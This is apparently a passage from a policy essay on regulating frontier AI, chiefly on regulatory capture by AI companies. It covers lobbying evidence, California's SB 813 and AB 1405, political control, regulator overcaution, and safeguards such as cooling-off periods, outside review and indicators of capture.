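When the evidence for a public rating is secret, someone independent has to check that it supports the rating. British courts use "special advocates" in some national-security cases. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person who can't, though they can rarely discuss the case with that person once they have seen it. A panel for AI would also need engineers who could rerun the tests. Few people have both the clearance and the skill, and many of those who do will have worked for a developer or the government.

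Legislative committees can also hear secret evidence, and the four House members offered to hold a classified meeting with Commerce. A committee can notice a pattern across many orders, change the law or cut a budget. But it can't give a developer its model back, it has few technical staff, and members of the president's party may not want to embarrass him. Cleared reviewers are therefore the better forum for a single order. The committee should receive every order and the reviewers' ruling on it, so that it can see whether the agency keeps losing.

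Secrecy should also end at some point. A flaw that the developer has fixed in every copy is much less useful to an attacker a year later, but the evidence may still show whether the regulator judged the flaw well. A law could require the regulator to publish its full reasons after 12 months unless the reviewers agree to a delay. They might do so if the reasons reveal a method of making a virus, which may always be dangerous.

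### People abroad

Thomas defends denying foreign developers a vote in an American self-regulatory organization by comparing them to foreign companies that list their shares in New York under rules they didn't help write. The comparison is fair for companies, which can leave the American market if they dislike the terms, but it doesn't extend to people in other countries, who can't opt out of an epidemic that began with a model another government approved.

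About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States. If an AI-enabled epidemic killed a million people, spread evenly across the world's population, about 40,000 of them would be Americans. An American regulator that considered only American deaths would count one in 25 of the deaths, while American companies earned much of the profit. American voters could fully approve a limit that was far too lax for everyone else.

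Foreigners have few legal ways to object. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the Constitution. World Trade Organization rules require governments to let other members comment on many new technical regulations, but those rules cover goods, so they may not apply to a model that people use over the internet.

Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats on an American standards body for allied governments. That would give Britain or Japan a say, but most of the world's people live in countries that would not get one.

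Nuclear regulation has a broader precedent. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, which most European countries have joined, a government planning a project that could cause serious harm across a border must notify the countries at risk and let their citizens comment. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain had broken this duty when it approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, even though Britain considered serious harm abroad unlikely.

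A similar duty would suit a proposed risk limit for AI, because the regulator can publish a draft limit without revealing test results. It would not suit an urgent flaw in a particular model, because a warning to 190 governments would soon leak. The regulator could tell governments once the developer had fixed the flaw, or earlier if they had to protect their hospitals and power grids.

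## Preventing capture by the regulated companies

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated companies and away from the public's. It can happen even when a regulator gives reasons for its decisions, holds hearings and answers appeals. It doesn't require bribery, and officials may believe they are serving the public.

### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

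Stigler argued that a few companies each gain a great deal from such a rule, while the cost is spread over so many people that none of them has much reason to fight it. Suppose a lax rule saves each of five AI developers $60 million a year and costs each of 340 million Americans $2. The public loses $680 million and the companies gain only $300 million, but each company can pay a team of lobbyists to defend the rule, and few people would spend a day at a hearing to save $2.

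Companies also have information and staff that the regulator needs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know much less than the companies do. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, warns that capture becomes more likely if regulators depend entirely on companies for technical knowledge. An official who can't test a model for hacking ability will ask people who can, and most of them work for developers. They may give accurate advice but leave out a test on which their employer's model does badly.

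People also move between regulators and the companies they regulate. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, and a former official who joins one brings valuable contacts. Two experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticised the technology industry. After helping to found the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

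Capture through a shared outlook is harder to detect because it doesn't require a job offer or payment. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about financial regulation, called this cultural capture. Regulators tend to adopt the views of people they admire, know socially or see as members of their own group. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside critics as out of date and claim that people who build AI aren't afraid of it. An official who wants to seem well informed may be too embarrassed to ask a basic question about safety.

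### Testing a claim of capture

Accusations of capture are easy to make, and companies sometimes make them about rules they dislike. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy shifted from the public interest towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted to cause it.

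Suppose a regulator raises its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and one developer's model drops out of the upper risk class. If tests had found models between the two thresholds harmless, the change may serve the public. If some were dangerous but the regulator raised the threshold to reduce its own work, the decision is bad but isn't capture. To prove capture, a critic would need evidence that the developer pressed for the change and that its pressure affected the decision.

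Companies and the public can want the same rule for different reasons, so industry support for a rule doesn't prove capture. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, describes the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and bootleggers support it because they can then sell to Sunday's drinkers. The bootleggers' support doesn't make the Baptists wrong, but it gives legislators a reason to look closely at the exemptions, since supporters may profit from them.

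Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which a regulator still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a new system. If companies have weakened one test in an otherwise useful scheme, the capture is weak, and the legislature should repair the test rather than abolish or replace the scheme.

### What companies can gain from each function

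A company can save the most by keeping its products out of a risk class. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. By that reasoning, most of the duties would fall on the customers. The argument suited OpenAI but was also reasonable, since a model that drafts letters does not endanger anyone merely because another company could use it to score exams.

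Other groups can profit from a class boundary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether technology companies are the main danger, because they have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It predicts pressure from professions and industries that AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and media companies. A doctors' association, for instance, might want diagnostic software in the strictest class partly to protect its members' income.

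The cost of meeting a certification standard can protect incumbents. A $10 million certificate takes 0.05% of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $20 million. The expense may be justified if both companies' models are equally dangerous, but the regulator should check whether a cheaper test would find the same faults. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may also want a law to adopt their existing practices. This would add little to their own costs, while their competitors would have to catch up.

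A regulator can't tell who wanted a change to a trigger from its direction, because companies can benefit from either a higher or a lower one. A developer planning a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would prefer a trigger of 10^26, because the run would then escape the duties. A developer already far above 10^26 might prefer a lower trigger that burdens smaller rivals.

Regulated companies can most easily influence a risk limit through the assumptions behind it, such as the number of capable attackers. Few people outside the regulator would notice, because the published limit stays the same.

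### Evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer attention towards some problems and solutions |
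| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials in meetings, at dinners and at events |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Fund research and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts or publicise only favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from the prestige of their executives and engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsor articles and events, and cultivate journalists |

Most of the interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run already cost $1 billion. Most of the interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy at that point.

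The counts reflect expert opinion and do not measure how much any channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered, which may have raised the counts. The interviews took place before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about capture of a working regulator.

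In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 examples in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common kinds were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or disputed readings of existing laws. The examples are useful for recognising tactics, but they can't show how common the tactics are, because journalists report conflict more readily than routine cooperation. An example that fits a pattern meets Carpenter and Moss's test only if policy changed as a result.

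#### Who gives regulators evidence

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 written comments on 40 US government consultations about AI, using a language model to extract the citations. In comments of equal length, civil-society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if companies captured regulators by swamping them with technical material.

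This is good evidence against one simple account of capture, but it doesn't rule out others. The study excluded reports attached to comments, and a company can supply its own data without citing anything. Companies also meet officials in private. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final American rules, so commenters who cite less may still get more of what they want.

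#### Money, meetings and seats

Companies are lobbying heavily on AI. According to data cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The industry is therefore funding both sides, and one part of it could capture a regulator at the expense of another.

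In Europe, industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023, according to one of Wei's interviewees. The strongest claim that lobbying changed the rules concerns Article 6(3) of the AI Act, which lets developers exempt some systems from the high-risk class. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who attributes its broad exemptions to industry lobbying. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such exemption, so policy moved in the direction companies wanted. It is harder to decide whether it also moved away from the public interest. Exempting a tool that only reformats CVs harms almost nobody, but the European Parliament's lawyers warned in 2023 that the exemption would give developers too much discretion.

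Industry also has a strong position in the committees that write technical standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Many of the engineers who understand the products work for the companies that make them, so a majority isn't proof of capture. But companies can send paid staff to every meeting for years, which is impossible for a consumer group with one volunteer. One of Wei's interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the committees' work.

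### OpenAI, Anthropic and California's new laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 813, California's law on IVOs, and AB 1405, its law on auditors. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic had endorsed both bills by August 2026 and that OpenAI announced its support hours before the governor signed them on 9 September.

The suspicion of industry influence starts with the changes to SB 813. The July version would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, with AI businesses holding only two of its seven seats, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state standards, and made clear that no developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). OpenAI announced its support about two weeks later.

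The signed text, reproduced by GovBuddy, also benefits developers. It requires the working groups that help to identify standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, and it lets a developer use an audit as evidence in its defence if someone sues. Large companies can easily afford an audit, but a start-up may not be able to. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, warned the day after the amendments that courts' use of audits could make companies feel obliged to buy them, even though they are voluntary.

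On a favourable reading, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a modest improvement that many independent people also wanted. Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored SB 813, and AI safety groups supported the July version while technology trade associations opposed it. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney says the law carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. The working groups must also include AI safety experts.

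Anthropic had already asked for much stricter rules. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, and for the power to block the release of any that failed. A company that wanted only weak regulation would have had little reason to propose this, although a compulsory test could also burden smaller competitors.

Carpenter and Moss's test begins with the public interest. One reasonable view is that competent outsiders should check frontier models against standards set by a public authority. The Business Software Alliance would dispute this because it considers AI auditing too immature for a state scheme. On the first view, the August amendments moved SB 813 away from the public interest. But California previously had no scheme for designating IVOs, so the law was still a small step forward.

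The evidence of industry's role in the change is mixed. Trade associations had opposed the July bill, and the Business Software Alliance welcomed the August amendments, so their pressure probably helped to weaken the bill. Neither the Assembly's analysis nor the Alliance's letter shows that OpenAI or Anthropic asked for the amendments. OpenAI's membership in the Alliance is weak evidence that it did, because the Alliance still opposed the bill that OpenAI went on to support.

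Capture by OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore unproven. The claim that trade associations helped to weaken SB 813 has better support. The state must publish its criteria for choosing IVOs by January 2028, and that decision will provide better evidence. If company engineers propose tests that their own models already pass, and officials adopt them over the safety experts' reasoned objections, the case for capture will be much stronger.

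### Political control and excessive caution

A regulator that resists companies can still be too obedient to the government. Thomas expects any American supervisor of AI to follow the party in power, wherever Congress puts it. An elected government is entitled to change the rules through the law, but there is a danger that it will use the regulator against its critics. If two models fail the same test by the same margin and the regulator suspends only the one whose developer has quarrelled with the president, the failed test is not the real reason for the suspension. The Fable 5 order raised a suspicion of this kind.

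Companies can also capture a regulator through politicians. Birhane and colleagues found reports of large donations to political parties and of officials who owned shares in companies they regulated. In such cases, giving ministers more control over the regulator would help the companies with the most influence over ministers. Funding the regulator through an industry levy reduces politicians' control of its budget, but if companies can threaten to withhold the levy, they gain leverage over the regulator themselves.

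Excessive caution has a different cause. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and President Kennedy rightly gave her a medal. A reviewer who approves a good drug six months early gets no such recognition, because the patients it saves don't know that they would have died if the review had been slower.

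An AI regulator will face the same imbalance. Suppose it must decide on 100 medical models, of which 99 would each save ten lives a year and one would cause 200 deaths a year. Approving them all would save a net 790 lives a year, but the official who approved the bad one could lose their job. Refusing all 100 would be much safer for the official, but those 790 lives a year would be lost. It would also suit companies whose older models were already on sale, so a long list of refusals may be a sign of caution, capture or both.

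Deadlines are an imperfect remedy. Since 1992 the FDA has had target dates for its decisions on new drugs. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before those dates were more likely to have serious safety problems later, which suggests that reviewers had rushed. A better approach would be for the regulator to publish an estimate of the benefits lost each time it refuses a model, and to have a separate team review a sample of refusals as well as approvals.

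### How well the defences work

#### Seats and employment rules

Many proposals give the public seats on a regulator's board, but there is little direct evidence that this prevents capture. Public representatives may have little time or technical help, and their interests can change, as critics of FINRA's board have warned. They are likely to be more effective if they have paid staff and can put their own proposals to a vote. Nguyen and colleagues would also protect funding for assessing effects on people's rights, so that industry-funded work on cyber or biological threats doesn't displace those assessments.

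Cooling-off periods stop officials from joining a regulated company for a time after they leave government, because officials may favor companies that could hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But the hope of a private job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency had generally been more aggressive in their cases, perhaps to show off their skill.

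Long bans can also drive away good applicants. Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that utility regulators in American states with employment restrictions had less expertise and served shorter terms than those in other states. An AI engineer who earns $200,000 at the regulator and could earn $1 million at a developer would lose $1.6 million in pay under a two-year ban on joining any developer. A one-year ban limited to companies whose cases the engineer handled would prevent the clearest conflicts at a much lower cost. The agency could also take staff off any case involving a company they are discussing a job with.

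#### Technical staff and outside review

A regulator depends less on companies if its staff can run their own tests, especially if companies don't fund those staff. Industry has funded some technical advisers in Congress. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. That may be because the advisers spot unworkable ideas, because they share the industry's outlook, or both.

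Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers, so that people don't treat it as a step towards a job at a developer. They suggest scholarships in return for public service, which intelligence agencies already use to compete with private pay. Thomas would give companies' safety officers a professional licence and a direct line to the regulator's board. A licence that remains valid in another job could make it easier for an officer to refuse an employer's request to approve a bad test.

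Outside review has the best experimental support. Rechecks were among the changes that made false reports much rarer in the Gujarat factory experiment. A regulator could similarly have an outside team repeat some of its tests. The team should also review decisions not to act. American regulatory review covers mainly new rules, so it can miss an agency that protects an industry by doing nothing. The legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz have argued for extending it to agency inaction.

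#### Published contacts and funded opponents

A public record of meetings makes capture easier to detect but does little to stop it. We know the 77% figure for the European Commission only because senior members have to register their meetings. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency would be enough, and one described dinners that stretched the legal limits on gifts. A useful record would therefore also cover social events, messages and the documents companies handed over.

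Paying public-interest groups to argue against companies can give the regulator evidence it would not otherwise see. The comments that Tran and colleagues studied suggest that such groups use their opportunities well. The money should come early, because one of Wei's interviewees thought the period before officials write a first draft matters most. The groups also need to be free to disagree with whoever funds them. If Anthropic or a rival developer provides most of their funding, the regulator may mistake a dispute between companies for a public debate.

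If a regulator can fund only two of these defences, it should choose technical staff and outside review, because public seats, published contacts and funded opponents all depend on someone being able to tell whether a company's technical claims are true.

### Signs that an observer can track

A journalist, legislator or researcher can look for the following signs without access to secret tests. None proves capture by itself.

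| What to track | Warning sign | Another explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with outsiders | Nearly all are with companies | Few other groups asked for a meeting |
| Changes between drafts | New wording matches a company's proposal, and no reason appears | The proposal was the best one available |
| Exemptions from a risk class | They repeatedly fit one company's products | Only that company makes such products |
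| Required tests | They match what incumbents already do, at high cost to others | Cheaper tests miss serious faults |
| Staff moves | Officials' decisions favoured their later employers | Those employers had stronger cases |
| Treatment of similar models | Companies on bad terms with the government get harsher decisions | Secret evidence separates the cases |
| Refused models | Many prove safe and useful in other countries | Their developers added safeguards later |

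The direction of a regulator's mistakes is especially useful for detecting capture. Suppose an outside team rechecks 200 decisions and finds 22 that were too lenient and four that were too strict. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. If 18 of the 22 lenient decisions favoured the two largest developers, which accounted for a third of the cases, the team should look next at who met those companies and what changed afterwards.
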